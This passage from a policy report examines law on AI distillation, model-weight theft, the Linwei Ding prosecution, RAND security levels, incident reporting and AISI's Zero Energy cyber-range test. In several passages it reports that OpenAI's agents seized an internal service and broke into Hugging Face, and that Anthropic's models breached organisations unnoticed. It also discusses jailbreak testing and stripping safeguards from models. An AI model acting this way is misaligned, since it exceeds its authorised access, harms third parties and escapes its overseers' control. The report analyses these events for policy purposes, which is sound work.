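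Copyright and trade-secret law fit distillation no better. The distiller doesn't copy the model's code, and copyright generally doesn't protect the model's answers because they have no human author. Trade-secret law is hard to apply because any customer can see the answers. The best trade-secret precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a claim over mass copying of insurance quotes that anyone could look up individually. But that case involved a proprietary database, and a model's abilities are not obviously a database.

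Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* sets out the contrary theory, which treats everything the model has learned as the secret. The owner spent billions of dollars on it and chose to offer only controlled access. The developer's case under this theory would be stronger if the distillers had obtained models' full private reasoning, but in July Sokhansanj saw no evidence that they had. The agencies' September advisory lists extracting "chain-of-thought" reasoning among the distillers' tactics, but doesn't make clear whether that reasoning was private.

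*You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* points out that European trade-secret law allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products, unless a contract restricts it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be more useful to a developer. A Chinese lab that knew the developer excluded Chinese companies, and lied to get access, might have committed the section 1 offence of unauthorised access.

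Breach of contract is the simplest claim, because developers' terms usually forbid using a model's answers to train a competing model. But the developer would need to sue a party that had agreed to the terms and had assets that a court could reach. Some scholars also doubt that these terms are enforceable, since they restrict the use of text that the developer doesn't own.

### What followed the accusations

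No American developer seems to have sued any of these companies over the campaigns, and no prosecutor seems to have charged anyone. The Center for Data Innovation thinks that campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violate the CFAA, but that criminal law often can't be enforced against people in China, even if investigators can identify them. Prosecutors face the same obstacle with foreign hackers.

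Congress and the White House have focused on sanctions and sharing information. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 43 votes to none in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations on it, and the president could freeze their assets. A White House memorandum issued the day after the vote promised to share information with developers and to "explore" ways of holding foreign companies accountable.

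The bill had not become law by July. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of 15 October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list, but that did not prevent the campaign the agencies describe. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* that the White House held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid increasing tensions with China. A government can therefore have the power to act against a named target and choose not to use it for reasons unrelated to gaps in the law.

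Technical defences, which developers introduced without a court order or a new statute, have had a more visible effect. In October Anthropic limited users' ability to edit a conversation's history, a trick that helped distillers extract reasoning, according to Zhou. In November a person familiar with Z.AI's plans said that better safeguards against distillation were partly why its next flagship model was late (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). That is one anonymous account, and new American limits on renting computing power abroad may delay the model further.

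Developers might do more against distillers if they could share information about them. Just Security reports that they share little because their lawyers worry about antitrust law, and proposes guidance followed by a statutory safe harbour for exchanging narrow security information. The safe harbour would change the law to help defenders without creating a new offence or a duty on developers.

### The legal risk to good-faith testers

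People who test AI systems for flaws have the opposite complaint, that hacking law covers too much. They send misleading inputs, jailbreak models and try to recover private data to find out whether these attacks work. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that a broad CFAA would deter researchers, who read terms of service and may abandon a test, rather than criminals, who ignore them. They also called expansive terms a form of "security theater" and thought companies would build better technical defences if they couldn't rely on them.

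*Van Buren* removed much of this risk. A federal court in Washington had already held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that researchers who planned to break websites' terms of service to study discrimination would not commit a crime under the CFAA. But the Supreme Court left open whether a contract or policy can make access unauthorized. Testers can also still be sued for breach of contract.

The Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research helps, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing under § 1030(g). It also covers only security research, and someone who checks whether a chatbot gives racist medical advice may be doing valuable work without looking for a security flaw.

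A company can protect testers better by inviting them to test its systems. Musser and colleagues note that many organisations already do this through vulnerability disclosure programmes. An invitation is authorisation, so a tester who stays within its limits doesn't commit the access offences. But the company sets those limits, and several workshop participants thought that flaws in AI attract so much attention, and are so hard to fix, that firms may prefer not to hear about them.

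In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. The promise about accounts also matters legally, because a tester who loses her account and opens another under a different name has done much the same thing as a banned distiller. If a court applied the CFAA to the distiller, the tester's legal risk would increase.

Laws against distillation could create a similar problem. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Technical defences can also hinder research. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise developers to "subtly alter" their models' answers to suspected distillers. A safety researcher who sends thousands of systematic queries could easily be mistaken for a distiller, and might then unknowingly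 publish false results based on altered answers. A promise not to sue wouldn't prevent this, so a useful safe harbour would also need a way for testers to identify themselves and some check that they are not distillers posing as researchers.

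## Theft of model weights and attacks on training infrastructure

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, not just the partial copy that distillation produces, and can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Stealing weights, or sabotaging the computers that train them, is almost always a crime, though for some insiders it isn't a hacking crime. Laws that require developers to guard against these attacks are much rarer, and most exist to protect something else, such as personal data or investors.

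The non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) chose to study the security of model weights because they combine everything that goes into a model. A rival needs data, research and a great deal of computing power to build a comparable model, but a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the stolen model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

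### Hacking law and trade-secret law

An outside intruder who copies weights is easy to charge under § 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA or section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act.

American prosecutors can also use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which contains two offences. Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) requires proof that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. Economic espionage (§ 1831) requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or one of its organisations or agents. Both offences also cover people who buy or receive a secret they know is stolen.

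Weights are a trade secret if they are valuable because rivals don't have them and the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. This gives developers a reason to protect their weights, although the Act doesn't punish developers who are careless. Their carelessness may instead let the thief escape a trade-secret charge. Motive can also be a problem for prosecutors. A leaker who posts weights online because he thinks powerful models should belong to everyone could argue that he wasn't trying to benefit anyone economically. A prosecutor would reply that free copies save downloaders a lot of money.

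Employees are harder to prosecute for hacking. Under *Van Buren*, an engineer whose job lets him open the folder containing the weights probably doesn't exceed his authorised access by copying them for a competitor. But if the developer lets him use the weights only through software that blocks copying, he would exceed his access by getting round the software. The CFAA's coverage of insiders therefore depends partly on the developer's security.

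The same test applies to suppliers. A technician's permission to replace disks in a data centre does not extend to breaking into the files on them. A manufacturer that hides a back door in a server and later uses it is an intruder like any other. But a manufacturer that sells a server with an accidental security flaw commits no crime, and the CFAA bars suits under the Act for negligent design.

The best-known leaks of model weights did not involve a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

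An AI agent could also be an insider. OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's internal services in July 2026, and an agent with that much access might copy weights outside the company without anyone telling it to. The hacking and trade-secret offences would then be hard to apply for the same reason as in the attack on Hugging Face, because no person would have intended the theft.

Insiders are easier to prosecute for sabotage than for copying. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) requires damage without authorisation rather than access without authorisation, so an employee with a valid login can commit the offence. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with its model training, and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). In a similar American case, prosecutors would need to prove that the intern meant to corrupt the training runs,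 but not that he lacked permission to use the computers.

| Attack | CFAA | Economic Espionage Act | British law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider breaks in and copies weights | (a)(2) | Theft; espionage if he means to benefit a foreign government | Computer Misuse Act, section 1; National Security Act 2023 if he acts for a foreign power |
| An employee copies weights that his job lets him open | Probably no offence | The same two offences | Section 1 if the employer had clearly limited his authority; perhaps fraud by abuse of position |
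| A supplier copies weights from a system it maintains | (a)(2) if it gets past a barrier | The same two offences | Section 1 if it knew it had no permission to read them |
| Someone deliberately corrupts a training run | (a)(5)(A) | No offence unless he also takes a secret | Section 3; sabotage under the National Security Act if he acts for a foreign power |

Britain has no general offence of stealing trade secrets, because English courts don't treat information as property that can be stolen. The National Security Act makes obtaining trade secrets an offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years, but it applies only if there is a link to a foreign power. An employee who sells weights to a private competitor might therefore face at most two years in prison, under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, unless prosecutors could prove fraud.

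### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The main American prosecution for stealing AI secrets was of an insider, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The indictment alleged that he pasted text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

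Ding's files described the chips, network cards and software that Google uses to link thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training and running AI models. They were not model weights. While still working for Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. According to the Justice Department, he assured potential investors that a modified copy of Google's technology would give them an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google.

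A grand jury charged Ding in 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A new indictment in February 2025 listed seven categories of trade secret and charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. None of the 14 counts was for hacking. A CFAA charge would have been difficult after *Van Buren* if Ding's job allowed him to open the files, as seems likely.

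In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on every count. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but acquitted him of espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

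Prosecutors had some evidence of a link to the government. Ding had applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China match international levels of computing infrastructure. The timing may have weakened that evidence, because he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads ended, and the judge was concerned with what he knew or intended "during the relevant period", according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

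On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today reports $25,000. The theft counts had a combined maximum of 70 years, and the espionage counts would have added 105.

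The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The result so far supports the claim that existing law criminalises this kind of theft, even without a hacking charge. It also suggests that economic espionage is hard to prove against someone who steals for his own start-up. An engineer who sold weights to a private foreign company might escape an espionage conviction for the same reason, even if the company later gave the weights to its government.

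### Why punishment cannot recall a copy

More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence. If he had taken weights, he could have used them throughout that period, and by the end the model would have been obsolete. Police can seize a thief's computer, but they can't be sure he hasn't made another copy. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which are hard to move over a network unnoticed but fit on a few hard drives.

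Theft also deprives developers of their main remedy against misuse, which is closing the user's account. Anthropic could close the accounts of the spies who used Claude Code, but a thief can run a stolen model without an account and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners of stolen trade secrets sue in federal court for an order barring a company from using them. Such an order helps against a competitor with offices in California, but it does little once someone has posted the weights publicly, because they may no longer count as a secret. Meta sent takedown notices after the LLaMA leak, but copies continued to circulate.

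Sanctions can reach foreign beneficiaries of theft without a trial. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus, which is a start-up programme, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, ABC News reports. A 2022 Act authorised sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets, and the government first used it in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The law firm notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thief or the beneficiary is overseas. Sanctions can make it harder for a company to profit from a theft, but they don't require it to delete what was stolen.

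### Who must guard weights and data centres

Google was the victim in the Ding case, and prosecutors did not charge it. No general American law sets a security standard for model weights. The federal government recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, and AI developers and data centres mostly belong to the information technology sector. Companies in these sectors receive advice and offers of help, but being in a sector does not by itself oblige them to secure model weights. A 2022 law directed CISA to write rules requiring critical-infrastructure companies to report serious incidents, but companies would report a theft only after it had happened.

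Some narrower duties protect the government's own information. Defence contractors must secure certain military data, for example, but those rules don't cover a contractor's commercial weights. Executive Order 14409 has a similar limit. According to Mayer Brown, early government access to a model would be subject to requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk. Those requirements would protect the copy shared with officials, but the developer's own copy could be less secure.

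Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gives operators more government support during an incident but doesn't impose a legal duty on them. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to regulate data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. That would include many sites used to train AI. But if an engineer with a valid login copies weights from a well-run data centre, the weakness is in the developer's access controls, and the data centre's operator may have met all its obligations.

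The EU's NIS2 directive comes closest to imposing a duty to protect weights. It covers providers of cloud and data-centre services, and requires security measures proportionate to the risk, including the likely effect of an incident on society. EU rules list the loss of such a provider's own trade secrets as a reason for it to report an incident. The directive doesn't mention AI developers. A developer that sells access to a hosted model is arguably a cloud provider, but the definition of "data centre service" excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own data centres and hasn't yet sold access to them could therefore fall outside these categories.

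Securities law mainly concerns disclosure to investors. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rules apply to Alphabet, Google's parent company, but not to a privately held developer. The Attorney General can ask for a delay on national-security grounds, which might well apply if a foreign intelligence agency had stolen the weights. Companies must also describe how they manage cyber risks, but the rules don't set a minimum level of security.

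Data-breach laws protect people whose information a company holds. All fifty American states require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal information, and the GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data secure. A theft of weights may expose no customer records, so these laws may not apply. A European regulator might still get involved, because models can memorise personal data from their training material, and the EU's data-protection authorities have said that models trained on personal data aren't always anonymous. But the regulator would be concerned with privacy rather than with what a thief could do with the model.

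A break-in at OpenAI in 2023 illustrates the limits of these laws. A hacker got into an internal forum and took details of the company's AI designs. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, because the hacker hadn't stolen information about customers or partners. It didn't tell the FBI either, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. *The New York Times* first reported the break-in more than a year later.

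Some AI-specific rules address security. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive cybersecurity measures. Without such rules, a private American developer whose most valuable model was stolen might have no duty to tell anyone outside the company if no personal data was taken.

### How secure developers are

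RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the system should be able to stop. The table combines these levels with descriptions of attackers' resources from a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

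| Level | Attack it should stop | Resources behind the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | An amateur's | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional's, against an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang's or an insider's | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
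| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels have no legal force, and RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. SL2 doesn't cover insiders like Ding, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. To reach SL3, a company would have to cut the number of people who can access the weights, require several people to approve sensitive actions and limit employees to software that makes copying difficult.

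Most developers don't publish which security level (SL) they meet. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that this wasn't public information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at leading developers doesn't reach SL5.

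If Thiergart is right, a foreign intelligence agency could probably steal weights from most of these labs without making it a top priority. RAND thinks the most capable states can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. The budget for each operation, up to $10 million, is small compared with the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, now an old model. The estimates may become too optimistic, because AI can give a small team abilities that once required a large one. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous, and proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level.

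Anthropic has been more open than most AI developers about what its security is meant to stop. In May 2025 it adopted a stricter standard, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't yet determined that the model needed it. Anthropic described the standard as suitable against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, whereas the previous one covered opportunistic theft. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the threats ASL-3 covers by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, when before it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

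Anthropic widened its policy again in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's security must now cover insider threats, and it recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. These industry recommendations also refer to RAND's SL4. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security based on RAND's levels once models reach certain capabilities. Recommendations for the industry or for future models don't show how secure a company is today.

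### Disclosed breaches

AI companies disclosed several security failures in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open on the internet, exposing chat histories and secret keys. In November 2025 OpenAI told some customers that an attacker had taken their names and email addresses from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in a software release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

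Only two of these incidents involved an attack, and the attack on OpenAI's customers went through a supplier. A law against hacking would not have prevented DeepSeek's or Anthropic's mistakes. None of the four companies reported losing the weights of a leading model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy would try to leave no trace, and a company that noticed a theft might not have to tell the public.

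### Whether self-interest is enough

One argument against a legal security requirement is that developers will protect model weights, their most valuable asset, without one. Competitors want the weights, customers would leave a company that couldn't keep secrets, and investors have paid for the training. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections without a statute requiring them, and developers know their own systems much better than a regulator does. A badly written rule could also divert money from security to paperwork.

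But a self-interested company has reason to prevent only the losses it will bear itself. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing its weights. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business and everyone else $50 billion, because the thief would use the model to attack banks and hospitals. A security programme costing $200 million a year would halve the risk. The developer would save an expected $50 million a year (1% of $5 billion), so the programme would not pay for itself. The rest of society would save an expected $500 million a year, so the total benefit would far exceed the programme's cost. These figures are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

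Lawsuits could in principle make a careless developer pay the victims of attacks carried out with its stolen model, but the victims would have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty to protect its weights from criminals. Many would also have suffered only financial losses, which negligence law rarely compensates.

The extent of the harm to the public is uncertain. If anyone can download a similar model a few months later, a theft mainly gives the attacker a head start. The argument for a security duty is therefore much stronger for a model that is well ahead of anything publicly available, especially one that its developer has judged too dangerous to release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it highly contested whether broadly sharing research insights (the methods used to build AI) is better for society than restricting them. Stolen weights are a more immediate concern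 because they give the thief a working model straight away.

Competition can also discourage a company from doing more on security than its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified its February 2026 policy mainly by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Strong security slows research, because engineers have to wait for approvals and can share less with one another. Requiring every leading developer in a country to have strong security would reduce that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not foreign ones.

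Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that even a willing developer might need government help with some of the measures for protecting research insights at the top two levels, such as vetting staff to government standards. Other measures, such as building suitable facilities, can take years, so a law passed after a major theft would come too late to protect the next model.

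## What cyber-defence agencies can see, require and stop

Governments already have agencies to deal with computer attacks, as opponents of AI-specific rules often point out. These agencies have done a good deal about AI without waiting for new laws, but they work mostly by giving advice. CISA, the NCSC and the EU's ENISA cannot require an AI developer to secure its model weights, stop a dangerous test or report that its agents have escaped.

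### Powers and resources

| Agency | What it learns without asking | What it can compel | Whom it can only advise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CISA (US) | Activity on civilian federal networks; systems visible from the internet | Civilian federal agencies to fix flaws; internet providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable system | Companies, states, cities and hospitals |
| NCSC (UK) | Intelligence from GCHQ; systems visible from the internet | Nothing | Government, regulators, companies and the public |
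| ENISA (EU) | Summaries of serious incidents from national authorities; manufacturers' reports of flaws under attack | Nothing | EU institutions, governments and companies |

CISA is strongest inside the federal government. It has sensors on civilian agencies' networks and can search those networks for intruders without asking permission. If OpenAI's agents had broken into one of these agencies in July instead of Hugging Face, CISA might have noticed them itself. It doesn't have this access to private networks. It can use subpoenas only to identify the owners of vulnerable systems in order to warn them, and it can't make them act on the warning.

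The NCSC leaves enforcement to the regulators for sectors such as energy and transport. Companies may be quicker to ask it for help because it can't fine them. ENISA is less directly involved in responding to attacks, since national authorities in each EU country handle incidents and enforce the rules.

CISA's staff fell from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year. Its budget was close to $3 billion, and in 2025 the administration asked Congress to cut it by almost $500 million. ENISA has a little over 100 staff and a regular budget of roughly €25 million a year. Britain doesn't publish a separate budget for the NCSC, which is funded from the same account as MI5 and MI6.

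Executive Order 14409 gave CISA more to do, and the White House told the federal personnel office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists. But the order depends on money Congress has already approved, so it doesn't reverse CISA's losses.

### The NCSC's forecasts

According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but it is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a probability of about 80 to 90%. The NCSC's separate assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources.

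The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI can find. Outsiders can't check the classified evidence, and the prediction is hard to judge without knowing how much AI an attack must involve or how much damage it must do. On a loose definition, something close to it has already happened. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

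### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, published better evidence on 1 December 2026. Its hardest "cyber range", a simulated network for models to attack, is called Zero Energy and represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

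AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for the models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range had stronger defences and no deliberate way in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate areas for corporate systems, administration and research. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take administrative control of the research area without human help.

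The results below are from Zorz and from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All three models came out between July and November 2026, so OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to solving every completed one within a few months. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until next year.

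These costs are very low. The $10,000 budget of the attacker in RAND's second security level would pay for about 60 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ordinary customers couldn't simply buy those runs, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model could stay hidden from competent defenders or do lasting damage.

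Other differences could make the range easier or harder to attack than a real network. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, but many real companies are further behind on updates. The range was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. A larger network would take longer to explore but would probably have more weak points. Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence about this network but much weaker evidence about others.

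AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's recommended security standards. The NCSC also warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

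The safeguards may not matter for long, because people can often remove them from models they download. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's reporting suggests that downloadable models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and the NCSC expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. AISI's test without safeguards may therefore be a fair guide to what attackers will have by then.

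### American reporting law

Agencies can't help with attacks they don't know about, so how much they can do depends heavily on who has to report. The main US reporting law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Once CISA's final rule takes effect, the law will require certain companies to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. The proposal is still a useful guide, although the final rule could differ.

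CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover more than 316,000 organisations. Most companies in a critical-infrastructure sector would have to report unless they counted as small businesses. A large AI developer would probably belong to the information technology sector, so it would have to report a major theft of its weights.

An AI developer would usually not have to report that its agents had broken into someone else's systems, because the duty to report falls on the organisation whose systems were affected. Hugging Face might have had to report July's break-in if it was large enough, but it couldn't have named OpenAI at first. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not have reported them.

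OpenAI's agents had also taken over one of the company's own services by 5 July. OpenAI might have had to report this as a serious loss of control over its own system. But CIRCIA, which was written for outside intruders, defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and OpenAI could argue that its own agents, running in its own test, don't meet that definition.

Companies can also share information voluntarily. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they exchange technical warnings about threats. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) noted in June 2026 that the Act had lapsed repeatedly and been renewed only temporarily each time. Lawyers are unlikely to approve a long-term sharing arrangement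 if the protection may run out in a few months.

### European and British reporting law

Under the EU's NIS2 directive, a company must state in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act. It must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and, within a month, a final report that gives the likely cause. These reports go to national authorities or response teams. ENISA receives anonymised summaries every three months, which may help it spot trends but arrive too late to stop an attack.

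NIS2 applies to incidents that significantly affect the services a company provides. An AI developer that counts as a cloud provider would have to report an attack that shut down its service, but probably not a test in which its agents entered another company's systems, because the developer's own customers would have noticed no difference.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. If criminals exploited a flaw in a programming agent that customers install on their computers, the developer might have to report it. The duty concerns product flaws, so it wouldn't necessarily apply if a customer broke into a company using an agent that was working as designed.

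Britain's current rules, from 2018, give certain operators and digital companies 72 hours to report incidents that seriously affect their services. A company might not have to report a spy who copied its files without disrupting anything. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also regulate data centres and require companies to report significant breaches that haven't yet caused disruption. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), companies would send an initial notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC.

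Some companies would also have to warn affected customers. According to UK government material, regulators could designate "critical suppliers", which would then have to meet security requirements. If a health service came to depend on one company's AI, a regulator might designate that company because of this dependence, not because the model could hack. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes the bill as narrower than NIS2 and less prescriptive about security measures.

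| Law | Must an AI developer report an attack on itself? | Must it report its agents' attack on someone else? | Must the report mention AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Probably, if it is large and the attack is serious | Usually not | Not specifically, but it must describe the attacker's methods |
| NIS2 | Yes, if the law covers its service and the effect is significant | Probably not | Not specifically, but it must give the likely cause |
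| UK bill, before any regulations on AI incidents | Yes, if the law covers its service and the incident is significant | Probably not | Not specifically, but it must describe the incident |

Adding a question about AI to these forms would be easy, but the answers might not be very useful, because a victim can see what an intruder did to its systems but often can't tell whether a person or an agent did it. The company running the model has much better records, such as the logs that OpenAI and Anthropic later searched. Some AI statutes impose separate reporting duties on developers, but none of the three general laws in the table is designed to collect the information in those logs.

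### The October amendment on AI incidents

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-related attacks and loss of control. One idea was to identify and report near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. On 5 July, for example, OpenAI's agents took over an internal service. A report that day would have given the authorities six days' warning before the break-in at Hugging Face began. They might also have missed its significance, but they could at least have asked why hacking tests were about to resume.

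The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and put the details in secondary legislation, made under powers Parliament gives them. Until they do, developers can't tell from the amendment what to report or when.

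Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is consistent with the government's account, because a clause with a modest purpose can still confer wide powers. A clause limited to British companies might have been useless, since the best-known developers are American. It is unclear, however, how Britain would enforce an inspection on a company with no staff or assets there.

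The government also committed to limiting which countries Britain can share information with under the bill. According to Telecompaper, the permitted partners are the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The list does not include Japan and South Korea, where police have handled several of the known AI-assisted hacking cases.

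The bill was not yet law in early December. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December.

### What agencies have added without new AI laws

The most ambitious American addition is the clearinghouse for software flaws, which Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form. Its job is to coordinate searches for flaws, verify reported ones, decide which to fix first and help distribute the fixes. This is useful because several AI systems may find the same flaw at once, and a small volunteer team maintaining a program can't deal with hundreds of unchecked reports.

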